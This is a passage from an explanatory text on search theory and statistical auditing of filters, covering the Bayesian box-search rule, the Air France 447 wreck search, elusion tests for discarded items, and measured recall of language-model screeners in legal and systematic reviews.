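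A filter also has no measure like distance to show in advance which items it is likely to miss. Rescuers can measure how far a dummy lies from the path, and they know roughly why distance makes it harder to see. They can look up sweep widths by object size, weather and vegetation, and mark on a map the ground they have covered badly. The filter's own score cannot be used this way, because a relevant item it fails to recognise may score as low as thousands of irrelevant ones.

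The operator may not know which kinds of item to test. Koester and colleagues could choose their colours from records of what lost people wore. The relevant items an operator has already found are a poorer guide because, like retraining data, they come mostly from what the filter let through.

The most serious difference concerns repeated searching. The random-search formula assumes that each new stretch of path has a fresh chance of finding the target, so a search that finds 90% of targets has a coverage of about 2.3, and doubling the effort raises detection to 99%. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) proves that the true chance of detecting a stationary target under the theory's best search plan approaches 100% as search time grows without limit. This can hold only if further searching keeps reducing the chance of a miss.

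Running the same filter again may not reduce the number of misses. A filter with fixed settings gives an item the same score every time, so in the running example a second run would forward the same 900 relevant items and remove the same 100. The formula predicts that 990 relevant items would be forwarded after two runs.

Language models can give different answers from one run to the next, so running a model again can recover borderline items, but not those it always rejects. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 relevant items are of a kind the model always rejects, and each of the other 950 has a 94.7% chance of getting through. One run finds about 900. If the results for those 950 are independent between runs, a second run brings the total to about 947, and further runs can't raise it above 950.

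Human searchers can share a blind spot too. In the Virginia summer trial, one white and orange dummy stood 48 metres from the path and was visible for 50 metres of the walk. Anyone who knew where to look could see it easily, but all 31 searchers missed it.

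## When to search cleared ground again

When a search finds nothing, the planner must decide whether to search the same ground again or move on to somewhere new. In search theory, the decision depends on three numbers for each place: how likely the target was to be there before anyone looked, how likely a search is to miss the target if it is there, and how much effort a search takes.

### What an empty search changes

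The overlook probability, b, is the chance that one look at the right place fails. After an empty look, the planner applies Bayes' rule by multiplying that place's probability by b and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

*A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) gives a small example. A target is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a look in the right box finds it half the time. An empty look in the first box cuts its probability from 50% to 25%, and rescaling so that the two probabilities add up to 1 gives one third for the first box and two thirds for the second. An empty look in the second box then makes them equal again. A searcher who has looked everywhere equally well without finding the target therefore has no new information about where to look next.

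Ground that has been searched and cleared may still hold the missing item, unless the search was certain to find it. If the chance that the item is there starts at 50%, an empty search with a 90% detection probability lowers it to 9%, and one with a 50% detection probability lowers it only to 33%. That chance can rise again, because each empty search elsewhere makes it more likely that the first search missed the item.

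The target may be in none of the listed places. Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor*, suggest adding an imaginary place for this case. No look can find the target there, so the imaginary place has an overlook probability of 1, and its share of the total probability grows with every empty look at a real place.

### The rule for choosing the next look

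Suppose one target is in one of several boxes, and nobody chose the box with the search in mind. A box has a starting probability p, an overlook probability b and a cost per look c, and each look succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the searcher has already looked in the box k times, she should look next in whichever box has the largest value of

p × b^k × (1 − b) / c

The numerator is the chance, judged before the search starts, that the target is in this box, the first k looks miss it and the next look finds it. Dividing by c gives the chance of success per unit of cost. This rule minimises the expected cost of finding the target.

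Lidbetter credits the rule to David Blackwell, whose solution Matula reported in 1964, and to Black, who found it independently and published it in 1965. Richard Bellman had solved the version with perfect detection in 1957. Hall's *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities* (1976) names J. Kadane as another independent discoverer and gives conditions under which a similar rule is still the best when the overlook probabilities are uncertain.

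Black proved the rule with a diagram, but it also follows from swapping two neighbouring looks in a plan. Suppose look A has a chance x of finding the target and takes effort c, while look B has a chance y and takes effort d. Swapping them changes nothing before or after the pair. If A comes first, the searcher wastes c whenever B would have found the target, an expected waste of yc. If B comes first, the expected waste is xd. A should therefore come first if x/c is larger than y/d. Repeating these swaps sorts the whole plan by chance per unit of effort, highest first. The searcher can always carry out the sorted plan, because each further look in the same box has a lower chance per unit of effort than the one before.

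Suppose two boxes cost the same to search. Box A has a starting probability of 0.7 and an overlook probability of 0.3. Box B has a starting probability of 0.3 and an overlook probability of 0.1.

| Look | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Total chance of having found the target | Probability of A if still not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.270 | A | 49.0% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.270 | B | 76.0% | 87.5% |
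| 3 | 0.147 | 0.027 | A | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.027 | A | 95.1% | 38.7% |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.027 | B | 97.8% | 86.3% |

The order is A, B, A, A, B. A searcher who crossed off each box after one look would stop after two looks and have a 24% chance of having missed the target. If a look in B took twice as much effort as a look in A, the order would be A, A, B, A, B.

Now suppose there was only a 50% chance that the target was in one of the two boxes. This halves both starting probabilities, so the search order stays the same. But after five empty looks, the chance that neither box holds the target has risen from 50% to 98%, and the searcher may reasonably want to stop.

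Ross's *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* studies a version in which the searcher can give up. The best strategy is always either to look in the box with the highest ratio or to stop. The searcher can't always decide between them by comparing the cost of the next look with its expected gain. Suppose there are ten equally likely boxes, the target is worth €6, and each look costs €1 and always finds the target if it is there. The first look has an expected gain of only 60 cents, but opening boxes until the target turns up costs €5.50 on average, so the search is worth starting.

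The rule also ignores travel time between places. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total chance of detection depends on how many looks each place gets, not on their order. So when travel takes time and time is limited, a searcher loses nothing by making all her looks at a place in one visit.

### The search for Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Investigators worked out from its last reported position that the wreck lay within a circle 40 nautical miles in radius, an area of more than 17,000 square kilometres. BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), a report by the French air accident investigators, describes the two years of searching that followed.

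The aircraft had two flight recorders, each with a beacon that should have sent out sound pulses on contact with water. For the month that the batteries were expected to last, two ships towed US Navy hydrophones through the area, but the hydrophones picked up no pulses. The searchers then switched to sonar, which can detect the wreckage itself. In August 2009 they scanned a strip that the beacon search had not reached. In April and May 2010 they scanned nearly 6,300 square kilometres, mostly in areas that oceanographers had recommended after tracing floating bodies and debris back along the currents. Neither sonar search found the wreck.

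The hydrophones had passed close to it twice, on 22 and 23 June 2009. BEA estimates that they came within 2,350 metres of a beacon on the first pass and 2,000 metres on the second. Each time they stayed within 2,500 metres for half an hour, and an operator could in theory have heard a signal.

In July 2010, BEA asked Metron, an American consultancy, to map where the wreck was likely to be, given all the failed searches. The team included Lawrence Stone, who wrote the 1975 textbook on search theory. They represented the wreck's possible positions by 75,000 points (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*). For each failed search, they multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities so that they summed to 1.

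To do this for the beacon search, they needed its detection probability. They calculated that the hydrophones had at least a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon up to 1,730 metres to the side. They used 90%, the maximum they allowed for any sensor, because estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' judgment had tended to be too high in past searches. They also gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash.

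If the two beacons survived or failed independently, there was a 64% chance that both worked and a 32% chance that only one did. The hydrophones would detect at least one beacon 99% of the time if both worked and 90% of the time if only one did, for an overall detection probability of 92%. If the beacons were so close together that they would either both survive or both fail, the probability was 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The team gave the first assumption a weight of one quarter and the second three quarters, for a combined detection probability of 77%.

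The choice makes a large difference to the map. Suppose the area covered by one pass of the hydrophones had a 50% chance of containing the wreck before the search:

| Assumption | Detection probability | Covered area after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Beacons survive or fail independently | 92% | 7% |
| A beacon certainly works, with the sensor at the 90% cap | 90% | 9% |
| The team's weighted figure | 77% | 19% |
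| Beacons survive or fail together | 72% | 22% |
| Both beacons are dead | 0% | 50% |

Without the cap, a planner who believed a manufacturer's figure of 99% for a working beacon would have cut the area to 1%.

The team's method also made repeated passes look more informative than they were. It multiplied a point's probability by 0.23 for every ship's path that came within 1,730 metres. By BEA's estimated depths, both passes near the wreck were within that distance, so both should have counted. Two such passes would reduce the probability that the wreck was in a covered area from 50% to 5%. But a beacon that had failed before the first pass would also be silent on the second. The team's figures gave a 16% chance that neither beacon worked, so the probability of overlooking the wreck could not fall below 16%, however many passes were made. Allowing for this, two passes would reduce the 50%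 only to about 14%.

The team was more cautious about the search for floating debris. Aircraft and ships had found nothing for almost six days, which seemed so unlikely under the team's assumptions that the team allowed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. As a result, an area that started with a probability of 50% could not fall below 41%, however many aircraft had flown over it.

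Records of past crashes suggested that the beacons were highly reliable, according to INFORMS's *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (2011). The team still had doubts, so it drew a second map that assumed both beacons were dead. *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (2011), an earlier paper by the same team, puts the chance that the searches up to 2010 would find the wreck at 58% on the main assumptions, but only 29% if the beacons were dead.

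The next search began on 25 March 2011 near the centre of the circle. BEA saw no need to repeat the sonar searches with the same type of equipment, but it did use sonar on ground that only the hydrophones had covered. After about a week, underwater robots found the wreck 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, in an area with a high probability on the second map. BEA says this search cost about €4 million, compared with €12 million for the 2010 sonar search.

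Stone and colleagues believe that the beacons had failed, since the one that BEA recovered produced no signal when connected to a fully charged battery. BEA considers the test inconclusive, because more than two years later nobody could tell what condition the beacons had been in just after the crash. BEA also could not check whether the hydrophone operators had missed a faint signal, because the crews had not recorded the raw sound.

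Stone and colleagues argue that planning the 2010 search without Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. They were judging their own work, and one successful search is limited evidence for a method. But their second map was a good response to a specific doubt, and with it BEA did not have to rely on a single figure for the beacons.

### When the sensor itself may have failed

The team later decided that it should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together instead of using two separate maps (*Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, Stone, 2014).

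To see why in a simplified version, suppose the wreck has a 50% chance of being in the area the hydrophones covered. There is an 80% chance that both beacons work and a 20% chance that both are dead, and the hydrophones have a 90% chance of hearing working beacons. After the beacon search fails, sonar with a 90% chance of detecting the wreck scans everywhere else and also finds nothing.

| Situation | At the start | After the beacon search | After sonar elsewhere |
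|---|---|---|---|
| Covered area, beacons working | 40% | 6% | 21% |
| Covered area, beacons dead | 10% | 16% | 53% |
| Elsewhere, beacons working | 40% | 63% | 21% |
| Elsewhere, beacons dead | 10% | 16% | 5% |

The probability that the target is in the covered area falls from 50% to 22% after the beacon search, then climbs to 74% when the sonar finds nothing elsewhere. The probability that the beacons are dead rises from 20% to 31% after the beacon search and to 58% after the sonar search.

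The planner should therefore search the covered area again, but with a different sensor. Sonar would have a 66% chance of finding the wreck there, while another beacon search would have only a 19% chance, even if any working beacons had fresh batteries. A planner who had kept only the combined detection figure of 72% would also estimate a 74% chance that the wreck is in the covered area, but would wrongly give a second beacon search a 53% chance of finding it.

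When a whole group of items produces no hits, the group may contain nothing relevant, or the filter may be unable to read it, perhaps because the scans arrived in an unfamiliar format. If other filters or reviewers keep finding relevant items in similar groups, the operator has reason to search the group again and check whether the filter can read it.

### A plan can follow the searcher's beliefs and still do worse

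The search rule makes the best use of the searcher's beliefs about where the target is, but those beliefs may be wrong. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* shows that the best plan under her beliefs may not have the highest true chance of finding the target.

One of its examples has two areas, and the target is in the first. The searcher gives the first area a two-thirds chance and divides her effort in the way that her beliefs recommend. A second plan puts more effort into the first area. With two units of effort in total, the results are:

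| | Effort in first area | Effort in second area | Chance by the searcher's beliefs | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan by her beliefs | 1.35 | 0.65 | 65% | 74% |
| Alternative plan | 1.69 | 0.31 | 63% | 82% |

The alternative does better only because the target is in the first area. If it were in the second, the alternative would have a 26% chance of finding it, compared with 48% for the other plan. The searcher could not have known in advance that the alternative was better. The paper proves that nobody can find a plan guaranteed to have the highest true chance of finding the target at every moment, because such a plan would have to put all the effort where the target is. An earlier paper, *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2025), showed that under mild conditions some other set of beliefs would always have led to a better plan.

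Despite this, the rule is still worth using, as long as the searcher is careful about treating anything as certain. A long enough search will almost certainly succeed only if she gave the target's true position some chance at the start. If she gives an area a probability of zero, no number of empty searches elsewhere will raise it, and she will never search there if she follows the rule.

### Where to look in a discard pile

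To recover false exclusions, an operator can treat groups of discarded items as boxes. A group may contain many relevant items, so she replaces the starting probability with the number of false exclusions she expects the group to hold. She can then rank the groups by how many false exclusions a reviewer should find per hour of reading.

Suppose the scans in the running example come from three sources. Of the 1,000 relevant scans, the filter wrongly excluded 40 of the 80 from an old scanner (50%), 30 of the 150 from other hospitals (20%), and 30 of the 770 from newer scanners (about 4%). In one reading, a reviewer finds 70% of the relevant scans from the other hospitals and newer scanners, but only 60% of those from the old scanner, because its images are poor. Every scan takes equally long to read, and a second reading is as likely as the first to catch a given relevant scan.

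| Source | Scans in discard pile | False exclusions | Found per 1,000 scans, first reading | Found per 1,000 scans, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 2,000 | 40 | 12.0 | 4.8 |
| Other hospitals | 5,000 | 30 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Newer scanners | 83,000 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The reviewer should read the scans from the old scanner first, then have them read again before starting on those from other hospitals. This plan takes 9,000 readings and recovers about 55 of the 100 false exclusions. If she read each group only once and spent the last 2,000 readings on scans from newer scanners, she would recover about 46. Reading 9,000 scans chosen at random from the whole pile would recover about seven.

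The advantage of a second reading depends on how likely it is to find what the first missed. The first reading misses 16 relevant scans from the old scanner. If the second would catch fewer than about 53% of those, scans from other hospitals should come first. The second reading is more likely to find the missed scans if it uses a different reviewer or a better copy of the image.

The operator needs a basis for her estimates, such as a small random sample from each group. The filter's scores help her find borderline items, but not the relevant items that the filter fails to recognise, so she also needs to group items by features that don't depend on its scores, such as scanner type, file format, language, date and source. If she reads only targeted groups, she can't tell how many false exclusions remain in the others.

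The ranking can change when the estimates are uncertain. In *Optimal Sequential Search*, Assaf and Zamir (1985) studied how to find any one of several objects hidden in boxes when the searcher is unsure how the objects are distributed. The classical strategy of looking in the most promising box is still best with two boxes, but the best strategy can be very different with more than two.

An operator who wants to recover as many items as possible has a further reason to try uncertain groups. Suppose she can read 5,000 items, never misses a relevant one, and has two groups of that size to choose from. She knows that 1% of the first group is relevant. The second has a 25% chance of being 3% relevant and a 75% chance of containing nothing relevant, so its average is only 0.75%. If she read only the first group, she would find 50 relevant items. If she instead began with 200 items from the second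 group and switched to the first when none were relevant, she would find about 73 on average. Compared with reading only the first group, she would find two fewer relevant items if the second group were empty and 100 more if it were 3% relevant.

### Why running the same filter again adds nothing

The box rule assumes that each look has a fresh chance of success. *The Discrete Sequential Search Problem with Nonrandom Cost and Overlook Probabilities* drops this assumption and gives each look in a box its own cost and its own chance of success. This version is needed for a filter with fixed settings, because a second run rejects the same items as the first. The second run therefore has zero value under the rule for every group in the discard pile, whatever its cost.

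An operator who counts each run as a new search will become more and more confident for no reason. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a collection contains a certain document, and her filter lets through 90% of such documents. After one empty run, the chance falls to 9%. If she runs the filter twice more and treats the results as independent, she will calculate 1% and then 0.1%, although the correct figure is still 9%.

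A second search must differ from the first in some way. Lowering the threshold brings back items that scored just below it, but may not help with those that scored near zero. Converting a badly scanned document into readable text can help if the filter missed it because of the poor scan. A different model may catch items that the first one missed, though it will add little if the two share the same weaknesses. The operator should apply the change to the groups where she expects the most false exclusions. She should estimate its detection probability on items that the first filter missed, because a second model that catches 90% of all relevant items might catch only 20% of those.

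## Checking a random sample of the discarded items

The most direct way to estimate how many relevant items a filter has removed is to have a trusted reviewer read a random sample of its discards. This audit sample works only if the reviewer can recognise a relevant item by reading it. She can do that with a contract or a research abstract, but a rejected job application doesn't show how well the applicant would have done the job.

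### Why the auditor has to open the discard pile

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use two hypothetical cases to prove that labels on forwarded items can't put an upper limit on the number of misses. In both cases, the filter from the running example forwards the same 10,000 items, and the reviewer finds the same 900 relevant ones. The 90,000 discarded items are all irrelevant in the first case and all relevant in the second. A method that uses only the reviewer's labels gets the same data in both cases, so it must give the same upper limit on misses. If that limit has to be correct at least 95% of the time whatever the truth is, it must be 90,000 at least 95% of the time, because all 90,000 discarded items are misses in the second case.

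No operator would believe that all 90,000 discards are relevant. An operator may know roughly how common cancer is among her patients and work out a lower limit from that. The limit then depends on her estimate of prevalence, and it will be wrong if her patients have changed.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also work out how many discards an auditor must check. Suppose the filter missed nothing, and the auditor checks T of the N discards before declaring that there are fewer than m misses. Now suppose instead that m of the discards, chosen at random, are relevant. She has a T/N chance of checking each one, so the chance that she finds any of them is at most mT/N. If she finds none, she sees exactly what she saw before and makes the same declaration, which is now false.

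Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of a false declaration, and β the chance that she fails to clear a filter that missed nothing. Then 1 − β − mT/N can't be more than δ, so

T ≥ (1 − β − δ) × N/m

Here T is the average number of checks when the filter missed nothing. The limit applies even if the auditor chooses each item based on what she has already read and also reads every forwarded item. With β and δ both at 5%, ruling out 100 misses among 90,000 discards takes at least 810 checks on average. A simple random sample needs about 2,656, so a better method could save at most about 70% of the checks. To do better than that, an auditor would have to assume something about where the misses are.

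### How many clean checks a guarantee takes

If a share p of the discard pile is relevant, the chance that n random checks all come up clean is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, up to about 1% of the pile could be relevant (more exactly, 0.994%, or 894 of the 90,000 discards). Since the reviewer found 900 relevant items among the forwarded ones, recall could be as low as 900/1,794, or about 50%.

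This calculation uses the binomial distribution, which treats every check as an independent draw. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for the auditor never drawing the same item twice, and it gives a limit of 892. The gap between the two limits grows as the sample becomes a larger share of the pile. Both methods also work when the sample contains relevant items. The limit is the largest number of misses in the pile that would still give at least a 5% chance of finding so few in the sample.

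The table gives hypergeometric limits for the running example, with reading times based on the earlier pace of 89 seconds per item. The last column shows how often a sample would contain no misses if the filter had made 100.

| Clean checks | Misses could be as high as | Recall could be as low as | Reading time | Chance of a clean sample with 100 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 892 | 50% | 7 hours | 72% |
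| 1,000 | 267 | 77% | 25 hours | 33% |
| 2,656 | 99 | 90% | 66 hours | 5% |
| 10,000 | 25 | 97% | 247 hours | under 0.001% |

The filter in the running example has 100 misses, so a sample of 2,656 would contain about three of them on average. If the auditor finds three, her best estimate is 102 misses, but the 95% upper limit is 260, which puts recall at 78% or more. She can't certify a recall of 90%, even though the filter's actual recall is exactly 90%. A filter has to be clearly better than its target to have a good chance of passing.

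### Why recall needs a second number

To turn a limit on misses into a limit on recall, the auditor also needs to know how many relevant items the filter forwarded. In the running example, the reviewer read all the forwarded items and found 900 relevant ones. If nobody has read them all, the auditor can sample them too.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences, of which the filter forwards 30,000. The auditor checks 300 of the 70,000 discarded sentences and finds none relevant, so the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences. She also checks 500 forwarded sentences and finds 100 relevant, so the filter forwarded at least 4,983 relevant sentences. Recall is therefore at least 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or 85%. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. If the auditor had found two relevant sentences in the discarded sample,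 the limit would have been 1,668 misses, and the lower limit on recall would have been 75%.

So 300 clean checks guarantee a recall of 85% in this example but only 50% in the running example. The main reason is that relevant items are much more common here, so a few hundred possible misses are a smaller share of them.

An auditor could instead draw a random sample from the whole collection and calculate the share of its relevant items that the filter had forwarded. This estimates recall directly but works badly when relevant items are rare. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten relevant items. If the filter had forwarded nine of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%.

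### Why a repaired filter needs a new sample

Suppose a different filter has missed 300 relevant items among 90,000 discards. The operator checks a sample of 2,656 discards, finds nine of the missed items, and adds a rule to catch each one. If she tests the repaired filter on the same sample, she will find no misses and conclude from the table that fewer than 100 remain in total. But if the new rules catch only those nine items, 291 remain.

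The same problem arises if the operator learns only that the filter failed and then changes it, because she has still used the sample to choose the new version. She can use an old sample to repair the filter as long as she draws a fresh one to certify the result.

The more threshold settings an operator tests, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. An operator testing one setting needs 299 clean checks to certify that at most 1% of the discards are relevant. Certifying ten settings together takes 528 clean checks for each, if every setting has its own sample.

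Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a less demanding procedure for an operator who wants to choose only one setting. She sets her target and lists the settings in advance, then tests them one at a time, from the one that forwards the most items towards the strictest, and stops when one fails. She uses the last setting that passed. This procedure can go wrong only if the first setting that is too strict passes by luck, so each test can use the full 5% error allowance.

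### The elusion test in court

Lawyers call this kind of sampling an elusion test, because elusion is their word for the false omission rate. They use it in technology-assisted review, in which software selects the documents that lawyers read before handing over evidence. Factory inspectors have long used a similar test, accepting a batch only if a random sample contains no defects.

A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall, for the reasons given in the first section, so a careful protocol measures both piles. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a federal magistrate judge's order in an antitrust case about the chicken industry, set out such a protocol. When a party that had used review software believed that its review was complete, it had to draw three random samples:

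- 500 documents that the review had identified as responsive, meaning that the other side had asked for them
- 500 documents that human reviewers had read and rejected
- 2,000 documents that the software had kept from human review

A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from. The party scaled up the results to estimate how many responsive documents each group contained, then divided the number found by the total. A party that used only manual review also had to draw a sample, including 2,500 documents its reviewers had rejected.

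Suppose the reviewers in the running example recognise 800 of the 900 responsive documents they receive and accept no unresponsive ones. True recall is then 80%. Each responsive document in the sample of 2,000 software discards stands for 45. Suppose also that the lawyer finds five responsive documents among the 500 that people rejected. Her recall estimate will be 90% if she finds none in the sample of software discards, 81% if she finds two and 72% if she finds five. All three results could easily happen by chance with the same filter, but the order's formula gives a single estimate with no margin of error.

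Under the order, an estimate of around 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review, but it was not a pass mark. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were new and important or duplicated what they already had. The other side received copies of the missed documents, except privileged ones, so it could judge this for itself.

The protocol relied on the document collection being complete, so it could not detect a responsive document that a party had never collected or had removed by keyword search before the review began.

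### Deciding when to stop reading

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which try to gather all the studies on a question, face a similar problem. Their software ranks the records, people read from the top, and the software updates the ranking as they go. When they stop, the unread records are discarded.

Some teams estimate the number of relevant records before they start. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of a team that reads 100 of 10,000 records, finds five relevant and decides to stop when it has found 500. But the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 1,130. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated what would happen if a team sampled 1,000 of 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and aimed for a recall of 95%. The team would stop too early 48% of the time, and 29%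 of the time it would overestimate the total so badly that it read everything. It would reach its target and save some work in only the remaining 23% of cases.

Other teams stop after a string of irrelevant records. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested several stopping rules in 100 simulated runs on each of 21 past datasets. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the 95% recall target in 39% of runs. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports that recall in the worst 5% of runs on some datasets was 53% or lower.

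Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a stopping rule based on the hypergeometric calculation. The team switches from reading in ranked order to reading the remaining records at random. After each record, the software calculates how likely it would be to find so few relevant records if recall were still below the target, and the team stops when that chance falls below 5%. In the simulations, this rule missed the target in 3.3% of runs but saved only 15% of the reading. A version that treats the ranked reading as random did slightly better, saving 17% and missing the target in about 1% of runs. This version relies on the assumption that records near the top of the ranking are at least as likely to be relevant as records drawn at random.

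The savings are small partly because ruling out missed records takes more checks when relevant records are rare. One dataset had 47 relevant records out of 5,999. After the software had found 45 of them, the team would have had to rule out three more among 5,029 unread records, which takes about 3,200 checks that find nothing relevant. In another dataset, with 240 relevant records, the team had to rule out 13 more among 3,369 unread records, which takes only about 690 such checks.

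Published reviews often omit such checks. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 reviews from three sources with fairly high standards. Software excluded records automatically in 96 of them. Of these, 57 did not state a stopping criterion, and only seven discussed the bias that the exclusions might cause. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) offers a checklist for studies of language models as screeners. Researchers using it report all four kinds of right and wrong decisions, along with the miss rate, which the paper calls "Lost Evidence". Anyone who deploys a model should also set and justify an acceptable miss rate in advance.

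### Measured recall of language models

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) compared aiR for Review, Relativity's commercial language-model tool for legal review, with human reviewers' decisions in a real case, and reported 89% recall and 85% precision. Because the human decisions served as the answer key, a responsive document that both the reviewers and the tool overlooked would not count as a miss.

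A later study by Keeling's group at the law firm Redgrave used an independent expert instead and covered 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the study compared the same AI tool with a 24-person team that used older ranking software. The expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. The AI had selected 64 of those (88%) and the team's process 47 (64%). With only 73 responsive documents in the sample, the AI's recall could plausibly be from 78% to 94%, and the team's from 52% to 75%.

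Some literature reviews now check their own filters too. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a language model screened 2,245 records, and two researchers independently judged 385 of them without seeing its decisions. The 385 included everything the model had kept and a sample of what it had removed. The model had kept all but one of the records that the researchers accepted, for a recall of 99.1%, but that figure covers only the 385. On average, each removed record in the sample represented at least six removed records in the whole collection. If the one missed record also represented at least six, recall over the whole collection would be about 95% or lower.

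Checking only the discards that another model picks out gives less information than checking a random sample. In the comparison of screening methods by Figalová and colleagues, 209 records never reached a full reading because none of the four original procedures kept them. A later run of GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. The researchers reread the titles and abstracts of those 13 and judged 11 clearly irrelevant, but decided that the other two should have gone on to a full reading. The discards therefore contained at least two possible misses, but the total is unknown because nobody reread the other 196.

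### One audit worked through

The audit by Li and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is unusually complete. The researchers found four relevant records in a random sample of 600 of the 6,729 removals, which implies about 45 misses in total. The models had kept 264 relevant reports, so estimated recall is about 85%. The hypergeometric calculation puts the number of misses between 14 and 111, which gives a recall between 70%, or 264/(264 + 111), and 95%, or 264/(264 + 14).

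Li and colleagues drew the 600 records in three batches of 200, which happened to contain zero, three and one relevant records. Scaling up each batch separately would have given recall estimates of 100%, 72% and 89%. A team that checked only one batch might have reported any of these figures for the same filter.

The sample was also too small to certify a recall of 90%. Even if all 600 records had been irrelevant, the filter could still have missed 31 relevant reports, so the team could have guaranteed a recall of only 89%. The team could have worked this out before starting if it had a rough estimate of how many relevant reports it would find. The pass mark it actually used, a minimum share of correct removals, didn't require that estimate.

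### Sampling some discards more heavily

An auditor can learn more from the same amount of reading by taking extra items from groups where misses are likely, such as items that scored just below the threshold. Li and colleagues' study suggests how much more common misses can be among such items. After the initial screening, models proposed removing 544 of the remaining records. People checked all 544 proposals and reversed 28, or about 5%. By comparison, 0.7% of the random sample of initial discards had been wrongly removed.

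The auditor must then weight each group by its size. The discard pile from the previous section has 2,000 scans from an old scanner (40 false exclusions), 5,000 from other hospitals (30) and 83,000 from newer scanners (30). A simple random sample of 1,500 scans estimates the total number of false exclusions with a typical error (standard deviation) of about 77. Sampling 200 scans from the old scanner, 300 from other hospitals and 1,000 from newer scanners reduces the typical error to about 57. Each false exclusion the auditor finds then counts as 10 if it came from the old scanner, about 17 if it came from another hospital and 83 if it came from a newer scanner. Without these weights, she would greatly overestimate the total.

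Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the newer scanners. Even if all 1,000 checks in that group found no misses, it could still contain about 250. Sampling more items from the other groups would not reduce that number.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, had the same difficulty when checking a language model that labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model had missed 55% of the remote jobs, but the usual check, reading the postings it had labelled remote, would have found very few errors. Farahat therefore sampled the unlabelled postings in every group, most heavily where remote jobs were most likely. Most of the uncertainty still came from the largest group, where one sampled posting could represent 300.

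The missed jobs also paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs the model caught. The model tended to miss long postings that mentioned remote work only once, and longer postings were usually for better-paid jobs. A study that relied on the labels would therefore have underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Auditors who only counted the misses would not have found the cause of this error.

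### Checking in stages

The audit's guarantee no longer holds if auditors decide as they go along whether to stop early when things look good or carry on after an unlucky find. A filter with 100 misses has a 5% chance of passing one audit of 2,656 items, but a 23% chance if the operator keeps drawing fresh samples, up to five in total, until one comes up clean. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's stopping rule has this problem too, because it repeats its test after every record. They did not solve it mathematically, but their simulations suggest that it matters little in practice.

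A plan fixed in advance can allow more than one look by dividing the 5% among the looks. For example, the auditor could check 3,260 discards and pass the filter if she finds no misses. Otherwise, she continues to 4,910 and passes it if she has found no more than one miss in total. A filter with 100 misses has at most a 2.5% chance of passing at each stage, so at most 5% overall. A filter with only 20 misses would pass this plan 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the single sample of 2,656. However, the auditor has to read more, even when the filter has missed nothing.

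### When the reviewer is wrong

These calculations assume the reviewer judges every item correctly. If she overlooks some relevant items, a clean sample is weaker evidence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show the auditor can correct for this by dividing the limit on misses by the lowest share of relevant items the reviewer might recognise. If she recognises at least 70%, the limit after 300 clean checks rises from 894 misses to 1,277, and the recall guarantee falls from 50% to 41%. Ruling out 100 misses takes about 3,800 clean checks instead of 2,656.

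False alarms can distort an estimate even more. Suppose the reviewer wrongly calls 1% of irrelevant items relevant. A sample of 2,656 discards from the running example contains about three relevant items, but she will report about 30. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 1,000 misses and 47% recall, when the true figures are 100 misses and 90% recall. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would nearly double the estimated number of misses. A second reviewer can quickly recheck the 30 reported items. Relevant items that the first reviewer overlooked are much harder to find, because they are among the more than 2,600 items she marked irrelevant.

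In Li and colleagues' audit, the two reviewers agreed on 592 of the 600 records (98.7%) before discussing them. But they disagreed on eight records, twice as many as the four they finally judged relevant. The recall estimate would have been 80% with two more relevant records and 92% with two fewer.

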